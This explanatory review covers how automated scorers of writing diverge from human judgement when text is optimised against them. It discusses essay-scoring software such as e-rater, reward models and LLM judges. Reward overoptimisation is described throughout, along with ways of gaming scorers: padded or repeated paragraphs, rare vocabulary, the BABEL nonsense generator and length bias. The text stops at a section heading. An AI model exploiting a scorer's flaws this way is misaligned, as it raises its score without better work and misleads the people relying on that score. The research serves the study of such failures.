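# How automated scorers of writing quality diverge from human raters when text is optimised against them

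## What a text-quality scorer is and how its disagreement with readers is measured

A text-quality scorer is a computer program that judges how good a text is, either by giving one text a number or by picking the better of two. Testing companies use scorers to grade essays, and AI developers use them to rank chatbots and train language models. To build most scorers, developers collect human judgements on a sample of texts and adjust the program until its output resembles those judgements, though the match is never complete. A scorer may rate long or confident texts higher because the good texts in the sample tended to be long or confident. This does limited harm until a student or a training algorithm starts optimising text for the score. Easy ways to raise the score then become more common, and the score can rise without the text getting better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, a saying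 from economics that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

### Three kinds of scorer

Feature-based essay scorers are the oldest of the three. ETS, an American testing organisation, runs one called e-rater. Its features include measures of vocabulary, the proportion of errors in grammar, usage and mechanics, and scores for organisation and development, which it combines into a total. According to *Characteristics of hand and machine-assigned scores to college students' answers* (2008), e-rater derives its scoring rule from the grades that human readers gave to a sample of answers. Anyone can read the list of features and see roughly what earns points.

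A reward model is a language model altered to output a single number, which developers use as the training signal for another language model, the writer model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started from a model that could already write summaries, added a layer that outputs one number, and trained the resulting model to predict which of two summaries people had preferred. A reward model has no preset list of features to score, so anything in the text that helps it predict people's preferences can affect the score.

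The third kind, the LLM judge, is a general-purpose language model given texts and an instruction to grade or compare them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that received a user's question and two answers, and had to reply that the first was better, the second was better, or they tied. Some developers fine-tune their judges on human verdicts, while others rely on the instruction alone.

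Researchers in machine translation and summarisation were building programs for the same job, called evaluation metrics, long before reward models became common. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that the two differ mainly in that metrics are used to monitor a model and reward models to change it, and that both pick up accidental patterns in their training data. Citations between the two fields make up fewer than 10% of the total, and this separation can lead researchers to overlook useful tools. Gehrmann tested a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters on hard translation comparisons from a reward-model benchmark. It picked the better Chinese translation 86% of the time, against 80% for the much larger GPT-4o, though it did clearly worse on translations into English.

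### Fitting a score to choices between pairs

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns comparisons into scores. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the model sets the probability that a person prefers A at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is about 0.75, so the model predicts that three people in four would choose A. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, which is 0.29 if the person chose A and 1.39 if they chose B. After each batch of comparisons, the training algorithm adjusts the scores to lower the average penalty. Scores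 of 10.5 and 9.4 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters, so a single score from a reward model can't be interpreted until somebody fixes a zero point.

The same arithmetic determines how much a feature such as list formatting adds to the score. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a dataset used to train several well-known open reward models. When only one of the two answers was a list, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A scorer whose only input was whether an answer is a list would get the lowest penalty on those pairs by giving lists a bonus of 0.64 points, because σ(0.64) is about 0.655.

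A real reward model has the whole text as input, so it could in principle reward whatever made the lists good. But if the clearer answers in the training pairs are also the ones with lists, a scorer that rewards clarity and one that rewards lists make the same predictions and receive the same penalty, so the pairs give no reason to favour the first. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) say more generally, in *Reward Bias Substitution*, that no number of comparisons can determine the underlying reward, and that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to use length. Selecting for a high score then yields longer answers that are no more informative.

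### Two ways of optimising text against a scorer

The simpler method is best-of-n selection, in which the writer model produces n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one the scorer rates highest. This doesn't change the writer model. The search is mild when n is 4, but when n is 1,000 it will find answers that the writer model rarely produces, including some that the scorer ranks highly by mistake.

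Reinforcement learning changes the writer model. It writes an answer, the scorer returns a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Thousands of rounds follow, each starting from where the last one ended. Developers often subtract a penalty for straying from the original model, and in Stiennon and colleagues' version the quantity to maximise is

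R = s(x, y) − β log[π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the answer, and π_new and π_old the probabilities that the trained and the original writer model give to that answer. A large β keeps the model close to home. According to Stiennon and colleagues the penalty stops the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those on which the reward model had its training.

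The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, the usual measure of how far a writer model has moved, is the average of the logarithm in that formula over the answers the new model writes. It is zero if nothing has changed. If every answer the model now gives were about 2.7 times as likely as before, it would be one nat, the unit for natural logarithms. For best-of-n, the shortcut log n − (n − 1)/n gives 0.19 nats for the better of two answers, 1.8 for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. This is strictly an upper bound, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. For example, a model that nearly always writes the same answer hardly moves when someone picks the best of its attempts.

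KL divergence is a good measure of optimisation within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and also for the same damage. A writer model can drift in ways that raise the divergence without affecting the score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. When the researchers compared the two methods by score instead, the results looked much more alike.

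Best-of-n uses only the scorer's ranking of the candidates, while optimisation under a KL penalty also depends on the size of the differences between scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two scorers can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different writer models.

### Disagreement, a widening gap and reversal

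"Divergence" between a scorer and readers can mean any of three things, illustrated here with invented scores on a shared ten-point scale.

| | Before optimisation | Light optimisation | Heavy optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer's average | 5.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Readers' average | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Gap | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

The first column alone shows static disagreement, in which scorer and readers differ about texts that nobody had optimised. One set of texts judged by both is enough to establish it. For example, *AI-generated Essays* (2024) found that e-rater tended to give essays by language models higher marks than human raters did. The paper's explanation is that the essays had almost faultless language but shallow content, and that e-rater's features suit essays by people. Nobody had selected those essays, or trained the models, to raise e-rater scores, so the finding doesn't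 show what would happen if somebody did.

The gap widens from the first column to the second, even though readers' ratings also rise. Showing that a gap widens requires both the scorer's and the readers' ratings at two or more levels of optimisation, on a scale where subtraction is meaningful. Wahi suggests subtracting the gap's starting value, so that disagreement present from the outset is not mistaken for an effect of optimisation. He also warns against comparing gaps across benchmarks with different units.

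The gap between score and quality can widen even while the writing improves. Gao and colleagues consider a scorer whose output is true quality plus independent random noise. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of score brings on average Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) points of quality. With equal variances, that is half a point. Quality and the gap therefore both keep growing for as long as the optimisation lasts.

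From the second column to the third, the readers' rating falls while the score keeps rising. This is called reversal, or overoptimisation. Detecting it requires ratings at several levels of optimisation and a fall too large to be rating noise. The score and the rating don't need a common scale, because each curve is compared only with its own earlier values. The literature often treats reversal and the widening gap between score and rating as the same thing. For example, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines overoptimisation by the eventual decline in quality, then cites Gao and colleagues for the growth of the gap.

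Separating the rise in the score from the fall in quality changes how one interprets a result. In an experiment from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a writer model was trained on medical questions against a rubric, a checklist of criteria. Its result on a separate "gold" measure peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while the training score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two grew from 29 to 44 points. If the 29-point gap was measured at step 240, the gold measure ended near 28%, and about 12 of the 15 added points came from the rising score and only about 3 from falling quality. The change in the gap would therefore make the decline in quality look several times larger than it was.

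Noise can also distort measurements of this disagreement. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) follows a writer model trained against an LLM judge. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the model rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the rating from a separate gold scorer fell from 803 to 502. That fall is hard to attribute to chance, but a second writer model in the same experiment rose from 414 to 542 on the gold scale in only ten steps, so a comparison of two neighbouring checkpoints would be unreliable. The paper says that its curves do not demonstrate a decline in quality as people would judge it.

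Sources disagree, or at least make claims of different strength, about whether optimising for long enough must cause a reversal. The summary of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a rise followed by a fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. Wahi, describing the same analysis, lists four possible outcomes under stated conditions: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by recovery. As a counterexample to any blanket claim, he describes a scorer that adds the same constant to every true score. It is wrong about every text but ranks them all correctly, so best-of-n against it does no harm. The effect of optimisation depends on whether the scorer's errors fall on the texts that optimisation favours.

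### The measuring instruments

The usual test of an essay scorer compares its agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with each other. The standard statistic is quadratic weighted kappa, which *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) found to be the most common one in its field. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. Correlation is more lenient, since a program that marks every essay exactly one point too low still correlates perfectly with the raters. On eight sets of essays reported in *Using ChatGPT to Score Essays and Short-Form Constructed Responses* (2024), kappa between human raters ranged from 0.61 to 0.85, and machine scoring reached 0.60 to 0.84.

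The 2008 study of e-rater treats agreement between human raters as the upper limit for a machine. *Automated essay scoring using efficient transformer-based language models* (2021) sets a higher standard, under which a good program should agree with the resolved score better than two raters agree with each other. This is possible because the resolved score settles any difference between the two raters and so carries less of either one's noise.

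For reward models the statistic is simpler: the share of pairs in which the model picks the same text as a person. On news summaries, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with their labellers 66.5% of the time, and the labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. Although these rates are nearly equal, the errors behind them may be of very different kinds. Human errors don't all favour the same kind of text. If a scorer's errors all favour longer texts, an optimiser can exploit every one of them by making texts longer.

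In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a scorer's agreement rate predicts the results of optimising text against it. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, and used each in turn as the true standard for the others. Accuracy on fixed pairs had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-n and 0.61 with that of reinforcement learning. Scorers of similar accuracy could still lead to very different outcomes. There was almost no reversal when one model was the standard, while nearly every scorer produced one when another model was.

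Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use several human ratings of each text in a fixed set to forecast the gain in human rating at a KL divergence of d as A√d + Bd. A captures how closely score and rating are related overall, and B corrects for the effect of shifting weight to the high-scoring texts. Their forecasts were more accurate than those that used A alone. However, they tested them only up to d = 0.10, and even choosing the better of two answers gives d = 0.19 by the shortcut formula.

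*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents a yes-or-no statistical test of whether an LLM judge may replace human annotators. A yes applies only to the kind of text in the sample.

One way to find out what a scorer rewards is to measure a feature of each text, such as its word count, and correlate it with both the scores and the human ratings. If the feature correlates with high scores but not with high ratings, the scorer may be rewarding something readers don't value. Across five features, Bharadwaj and colleagues report an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. They used texts rewritten for the purpose because such correlations are hard to interpret in ordinary text, where long answers also tend to be more detailed and more often contain lists.

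**Matched pairs** are two versions of one text that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen an answer, for example, and then shorten the longer version. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that both texts would carry traces of rewriting. Skew is the share of pairs in which the scorer favours the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the scorer's choice differs from that of the human majority.

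A scorer's skew towards longer answers should match that of readers, who sometimes prefer the longer answer. But equal skew does not guarantee agreement. A scorer and a panel might each choose the longer version in 50 pairs out of 100 but never in the same pair, so they would disagree on every pair and miscalibration would be 100%.

The method depends on the rewriter changing only the intended feature, and an instruction to change nothing else doesn't guarantee this. In a similar test, Stiennon and colleagues asked human labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher 62.6% of the time.

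Researchers can plot **paired curves** by optimising text in stages and recording both the score and a fresh human rating at each stage. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of writer models under stronger and weaker KL penalties and had labellers compare each model's summaries with human-written ones. Researchers can observe reversal directly only with this kind of design. In a related result, Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of texts can distinguish a scorer repair that worked from one that shifted the fault to another feature or made the writing worse, even if the testers know the true quality of every text in the set.

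### Whose judgement counts as human

The readers in these studies range from trained raters to passers-by. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored them throughout. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed among themselves on 73%. The researchers took this care because labellers in an earlier project had approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. A reward model trained on labels like those can match its raters' judgements perfectly and still give high scores to text that a careful reader would think poor.

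Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited crowd workers through Prolific, an online platform, for four of their five features and took the majority of three votes on each pair. For vagueness, where the questions required specialist knowledge, three of the paper's authors did the annotation. In their agreement figures, a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so the lowest possible agreement is 67%. The 71.9% agreement for length therefore implies that only about one pair in six was unanimous, while the 85.7% for vagueness implies that more than half were. Some of the measured miscalibration on length must reflect disagreement among the raters about what they preferred.

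Voters are an even less controlled group of raters. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better answer, with no scoring guide and no check on whether they read to the end. Gehrmann notes that existing scorers often outperform raters without expertise, so a scorer that disagrees with a crowd is not always wrong. Experts also disagree with one another, as professional writers do about fiction.

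Paired curves require many ratings, so many experiments use no human readers. Gao and colleagues explain that the effects are small and that fitting a curve takes measurements at many points, each of which would need many labels. In place of human raters, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold scorer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised text against the smaller models while recording the gold score. This makes "true" quality easy to measure at every step. It also removes rater noise, since the answer with the higher gold score always counts as preferred.

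The drawback is that the gold scorer has its own biases. Gao and colleagues note that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to carry over. In Gehrmann's figures, for example, two recent LLM judges agreed with each other 89% of the time on whether summaries were faithful to their sources, compared with 73% for human raters. If a gold scorer and the scorer under test both overrate long answers, the gold score will keep rising even after readers find the answers too long.

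## Essay-scoring software and trained essay readers

ETS has used e-rater since 1999. The program scores essays for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. ETS also publishes a good deal about how e-rater works, which has allowed several people to write essays tailored to the program.

### How e-rater computes a score

*Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version of e-rater with ten features. Four come from counts of errors in grammar, usage, mechanics (punctuation and capitals, for example) and style. Two measure organisation and development, and two measure vocabulary through average word length and word rarity. The last two compare the essay's words with those in essays on the same topic that people had already marked. E-rater multiplies each standardised feature by a weight,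 adds the results, and rescales the total so that its scores have the same average and spread as one human rater's marks. According to *Overview of Automated Scoring for the GRE® General Test*, part of a research compendium ETS published in 2014, ETS chose a general model for the GRE without the two topic features. That model's formula therefore contains nothing specific to the question.

Organisation and development generally have the largest weights. In the 2006 model for seventh-grade essays, they made up 33% and 20% of the total. To compute these features, e-rater divides the essay into discourse units, such as a thesis statement, a main point or a conclusion. The 2006 version compared these units with the plan of a standard five-paragraph essay and gave no credit for main points after the third. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical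 Writing Assessment*, give simpler definitions for the version they used. Organisation is the logarithm of the number of discourse units and development is the logarithm of their average length, so neither depends on whether one unit follows from another.

The two logarithms add up to something familiar. If every word belongs to some unit, then

log(number of units) + log(average words per unit) = log(words in the essay).

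Ten units of 50 words each give 2.30 + 3.91 = 6.21, which is the logarithm of 500, the total word count. With equal weights on the raw values, the two features together would therefore reward only length. Unequal weights would also favour either many short units or a few long ones. In practice, according to Perelman in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* (2012), two ETS researchers found that they could replace both features with a word count.

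Length also affects the error features, although Attali and Burstein tried to prevent this. Long essays contain more errors, so e-rater divides the error count by the number of words. But many essays have no errors of a given type, so the program first adds one to every count to get a usable distribution. The feature is based on log[(errors + 1) / words]. This gives −5.5 for a faultless essay of 250 words and −6.2 for one of 500 words, which looks like a lower error rate. Attali and Burstein point out this side effect.

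They also remark that a program that measured only length would agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, but would clearly not be valid. Good agreement on ordinary essays is therefore weak evidence about what a scorer rewards. To support e-rater, they compared its scores on two different essays by each of almost 2,000 school students. The two scores correlated at 0.59, while the averaged marks of two human raters correlated at 0.58. That is an advantage over a single rater, though essay length may explain some of the consistency, since a student who writes long essays on one topic probably writes long essays on the next.

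### The 2001 challenge

A better test is to give people a reason to write essays whose measured features don't match their quality. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited people with expertise in writing to trick an early version of e-rater, and 27 sent in essays. They included students, professors of linguistics and ETS's own assessment specialists. Each received a description of e-rater's techniques and the cue words it looked for. For each GRE question, the writers were to write one essay that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. Two trained raters marked the 63 essays on a scale of 1 to 6. They knew the general purpose of the study but not what each writer had intended.

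The writers predicted inflated scores for 30 essays, and e-rater scored 26 of those above the raters' average. Eight were at least two points above it, but six were only half a point above, a gap that could easily be ordinary disagreement. The writers found it harder to make e-rater score too low, and succeeded with 10 of 24 essays.

Some writers produced the largest discrepancies between e-rater and the raters by repeating the same paragraphs several times, or by repeating one paragraph with a new first sentence, a few changed words and the other sentences in a different order. Others rambled or argued badly while using relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* (2013), a statement against automated scoring by the National Council of Teachers of English, adds that e-rater gave the top score of 6 to some essays that the raters marked very low. Essays with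 subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions scored lower than they deserved.

A companion study from the same project, which the ETS compendium also summarises, provides a rough baseline. It used GRE essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students who were not trying to fool anyone.

| Scores within one point of each other | Ordinary essays | Challenge essays |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained raters | 99% | 92% |
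| E-rater and a trained rater | 93% | 65% |

The raters agreed with each other slightly less on the challenge essays, while e-rater's agreement with them fell by 28 percentage points. This is the closest the e-rater literature comes to a measurement before and after optimisation, but the comparison is loose because different people wrote the two sets of essays and some of the challenge essays aimed for low scores. The challenge writers also worked from a description of e-rater and couldn't see a score and try again. With that feedback, they might have produced essays on which e-rater and the raters disagreed more.

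Powers and colleagues presented their results as a warning about using e-rater as the only scorer in important tests. ETS then patched the specific weakness. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report in a later summary, *Stumping e-rater*, that newer versions flag essays with this kind of repetition and send them straight to human raters.

### Nonsense essays and a detector for them

In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at MIT, and three undergraduates automated the attack with a program called the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language generator, or BABEL. It takes up to three keywords and writes paragraphs full of long, rare words that are structured like an argument but have no meaning. One essay includes the claim that "theatre is the most fundamental analysis of human life". The group designed the program largely around Attali and Burstein's published list of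 features and finished it in four weeks, meeting once a week.

For *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) submitted 38 of these essays to ETS's paid practice site for the GRE. None scored below 4, and 16 received the top score of 6. BABEL normally generates about 500 words, so he made longer essays by shuffling together the paragraphs of two outputs. Fourteen of the 16 top-scoring essays were 950 to 999 words long. Perelman takes this as evidence that length affects scores, and it probably does, but he gives no lengths for the other 22 essays, so the effect can't be estimated. He also had no trained raters mark the essays. They would almost certainly have given such incoherent text lower scores, but the exact gap is unknown.

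Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), researchers at ETS and the City University of New York, confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays for 100 test questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5 and flagged none. A 2016 version with new features for coherence and grammaticality lowered many scores to 3 on some tasks but left scores almost unchanged on others.

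The researchers then trained a classifier to tell BABEL essays from genuine ones that had received similar e-rater scores. It classified all 41,260 test essays correctly. It also flagged 90 of 434,656 essays from real examinations, where a false alarm would harm a student. Human raters had given 89 of those 90 a score of 1 or judged them impossible to score.

The classifier used the same features that had produced the high scores. BABEL's vocabulary was so unusual that its values on the vocabulary feature did not overlap with those of genuine essays. E-rater's formula cannot detect this because it adds up the feature values without checking whether each is typical. Rarer words may well accompany better writing within the range of ordinary essays, but the formula applies the same linear relationship far beyond that range, where no human marks supported it.

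Perelman replied that the detector solves a nonexistent problem, since no student can run BABEL in an examination room. Students can write at length and memorise impressive words, though, and he expects the detector to miss that. He also points out that the underlying scores stayed high, so the detector identifies one kind of bad text without changing what e-rater scores highly. Cahill and colleagues concede part of this, calling BABEL an extreme case and saying that an essay with a little nonsense among reasonable sentences would be harder to catch.

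One experiment counts against the idea that essay-scoring software is easy to game. ETS researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same score. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. A handful of memorised words seems to achieve little, but the experiment didn't test larger substitutions.

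There is some evidence that coaching already has an effect. In GRE data from 2009 and 2010, summarised in the ETS compendium, essays on general issues from mainland China averaged 3.41 from e-rater and 2.96 from human raters. For Taiwan the averages were 2.73 and 2.76, so the Chinese language is an unlikely cause. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools on the mainland have students memorise long, generic passages, which human raters mark down as off topic. An earlier ETS study supports this explanation, because it found a smaller difference on essays that analyse a specific argument, where generic text is harder to fit in. However, nobody observed the coaching. When five expert raters reviewed the essays with the largest discrepancies, their comments suggested that e-rater penalised language errors too little and gave too much weight to length.

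How much this affects students depends on how ETS combines the human and e-rater scores. The compendium describes e-rater as a check on GRE marks. If e-rater's score differed from the human mark by more than half a point, a second person marked the essay, and the final result came from people alone. By 2020, according to the ETS web page that Perelman quotes, the final mark was the average of the human and e-rater scores whenever they closely agreed. Under that rule, half of any inflation in e-rater's score that is too small to trigger a second reading ends up in the student's mark.

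### Whether trained raters reward length too

E-rater's weight on length can be defended as a reflection of human marks, because trained raters also give longer essays higher marks. According to Perelman's 2012 chapter, length accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in marks when students have 25 minutes to write. ETS found the same pattern while preparing e-rater for the GRE. The program rejected essays of more than 800 words as too long. Most of these had between 800 and 1,000 words, and in that range human raters had given the top mark of 6 to 35% of the issue essays and 74% of the argument essays. The essays dated from 2006 and 2007, before e-rater took any part in GRE grading. ETS raised the limit to 1,000 words.

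Such figures have two possible explanations. Raters may be rewarding length itself, or people with more to say may write more in 25 minutes. Perelman's other figures support the second explanation. Length accounts for about 20% of the variation in marks when students have an hour, 10% or less when they have 72 hours, and 1.7% in one set of untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words. If raters were rewarding length itself, they would presumably do so however long students had to write. But the figures come from different tasks and students, and a word limit reduces the variation in length that could be related to marks, so the decline is weaker evidence than it first appears.

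To separate the explanations, researchers can add words to an essay without adding content. The repeated paragraphs of 2001 did this, and raters and e-rater scored them differently. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, tried it more systematically on five other essay scorers, most of them neural networks. They altered high-school students' essays by up to 25%, for instance by inserting song lyrics, political speeches or unrelated lines from Wikipedia. Unrelated additions raised the machine scores on average. The 200 people asked to mark altered essays always scored them lower than the originals, typically by three or four points on a ten-point scale. These people knew the original's mark when they scored the altered version, so the study shows that readers object to padding when invited to compare, but not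 that a tired rater in the middle of a long session would notice it.

In ordinary examination essays, raters' marks rise with length, so a scorer trained on those marks will learn to reward length. This only partly justifies the scorers' behaviour, because human readers stop rewarding length when it adds no content, and the scorers in these tests often did not. Reward models for chat assistants have a similar problem with length, though the people whose choices train them are rarely trained raters.

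Trained raters are also an imperfect standard of good writing. NCTE contends that programs match human raters partly because testing companies train people to mark like programs, for example by telling them to ignore whether statements are accurate. An ETS study provides some support for this. Adding the two topic-vocabulary features raised e-rater's correlation with human marks on GRE issue essays only from 0.79 to 0.80, and the researchers concluded that content had not been an important consideration for the raters. That inference is too strong, since word counts are a poor measure of content, but the result is a reason for caution about treating raters' marks as the standard.

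The companion study of 2000 checked GRE essay scores against an outside standard, the participants' university coursework. When trained essay raters graded the coursework, their grades correlated at 0.31 with one human rater's marks on the GRE essays and at 0.24 with e-rater's scores. When the grades came from the students' professors, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.12. The human rater's advantage over e-rater nearly disappeared when the graders came from outside the testing system, although with correlations that low, neither predicted much.

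### Essays by language models

Language models can now mass-produce clean, well-organised prose with little thought behind it, which BABEL only imitated. Zhong and colleagues, whose study also appeared under the title *AI-generated Essays*, had ten models answer two GRE questions. Each model wrote 100 essays per question, instructed to keep to about 500 words. Professional GRE raters scored all 2,000 essays from 0 to 6, unaware that any came from a machine.

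| Model | Trained raters' mean | E-rater's mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Bard | 4.02 | 4.71 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 | 0.67 |
| Mistral | 3.85 | 4.53 | 0.68 |
| Koala | 3.79 | 4.45 | 0.66 |
| Llama (original) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

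E-rater scored every model higher than the human raters did. For issue essays written by people, the ETS compendium reports an average difference between e-rater and human marks of about a hundredth of a standard deviation, so even Gemini's difference of 0.30 is unusually large. E-rater also differentiated less between models, with average scores that span 1.3 points, compared with almost three for the human raters.

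The raters gave 78% of the original Llama's essays a 2 or less, while e-rater gave 78.5% of them a 4 or more. Vicuna and Koala are versions of Llama trained further as chatbots. This training raised the raters' scores by about two points but e-rater's average by only about half a point. E-rater's average rose less because it had already scored the bad essays as adequate.

The feature averages for mechanics and usage support Zhong and colleagues' explanation that the models' language is almost faultless. On both features, every model did better than a comparison group of GRE essays written by people in 2021. For grammar the difference was small, and two of the models did no better than people. On development, the human essays scored higher than those of nine of the ten models, which Zhong and colleagues interpret as a sign of strong structure and coherence. By their own definition, though,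 the higher score only means that people wrote longer discourse units, which work out at an average of about 73 words, against 44 for GPT-4o. The original Llama, whose essays the raters liked least, had the highest development score.

Nobody had optimised these essays for e-rater, so the gaps only reflect disagreement between e-rater and human raters on a new kind of text. There is also no sign that the gap grows as models improve, since the weakest writer among them had by far the largest gap.

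### ETS's position in 2026 and language models as graders

Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, gives the current view from ETS, where he is a director of research. He accepts that e-rater inflates the scores of AI-generated essays, but says this does not mean e-rater is flawed. In essays by people, accurate grammar and clear organisation often accompany good reasoning, so a scorer can use them as a proxy for it. Generative AI breaks this connection. Hao wants future scorers to give more weight to evidence, reasoning and depth of analysis, and wants the screening stage to catch AI-generated text where the rules forbid it. He considers the problem most relevant to unsupervised assignments, because supervised tests can keep AI tools out.

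His account of the mechanism is convincing, but AI did not create the weakness. Writers in 2001 produced polished essays with poor reasoning by hand, and BABEL, a program written in a few weeks, did the same automatically. Screening, like the BABEL detector, removes one class of texts without changing the scoring formula. Zhong and colleagues identified unedited AI essays with high accuracy using their own detectors, but they expect accuracy to fall once people revise the text or add their own writing.

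A scorer that takes in meaning as well as form might do better, and language models are the obvious candidates. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, had ten language models and two certified human raters mark 120 stories and emails written in Chinese by 30 American college students. On overall marks, the weighted kappa between the two human raters ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 across the four tasks. On every task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with at least one human rater more closely than the two agreed with each other. Gemini 2.0, a newer model, did much worse, with a kappa as low as 0.13 on one task.

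The separate marks for parts of the performance are more revealing. In all four tasks, the two human raters agreed with each other on task completion more closely than any model agreed with either of them. On delivery, the best model beat that benchmark in three of the four tasks. These two results resemble e-rater's old pattern of handling form better than content, but the marks for language use, where the models came out ahead in only one task, don't fit it. Small differences mean little with 30 texts per task and the best of ten models picked after the fact. One of the human raters supplied the models' training examples and guidance, which may have pulled the models' marks towards that rater's. All ten models are now old, and the students wrote for human examiners, so these figures don't show how such graders would score essays optimised for them.

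## Summaries optimised step by step against a reward model

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI increased the optimisation pressure on summaries in steps and collected fresh human ratings at each step, which none of the essay studies did. Their language models are long obsolete, but much of the later research on overoptimisation builds on this experiment, usually with another model in place of human raters.

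The posts came from the discussion website Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short summary. The team kept 123,169 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Roughly two thirds were about relationships.

### Training and checking the labellers

Stiennon and colleagues hired labellers through a freelancing website and two labelling firms, and paid them by the hour. New recruits first completed a paid training round, where they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries of it, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, because ambiguities are easy to miss once you know the story. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's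 comparisons came from a shared pool so that the researchers could track agreement.

The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons. Labellers agreed with each other on only 72% of the training comparisons. A majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one verdict per pair to cover more pairs.

The table below shows how often the larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, and two cruder scorers agreed with a labeller. One of the cruder scorers always picks the longer summary. The other is ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Both summaries in each pair came from the same writer model.

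| Summaries compared | Two labellers | Reward model and labeller | ROUGE and labeller | "Pick the longer" and labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, before optimisation | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Reddit, after optimisation | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% | 55.8% |
| News, before optimisation | 66.9% | 66.5% | 55.2% | 62.4% |

The reward model's training comparisons included no news, yet the result on news articles was a near-tie. This is less impressive because always picking the longer summary achieved 62.4%. On the optimised Reddit summaries, all the agreement rates were lower, and ROUGE did no better than chance. The rates of agreement between two labellers have standard errors of roughly 3 to 6 points, so we can't tell from the table whether the reward model or a second labeller better predicted a labeller's choice.

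### Human preference rises, then falls

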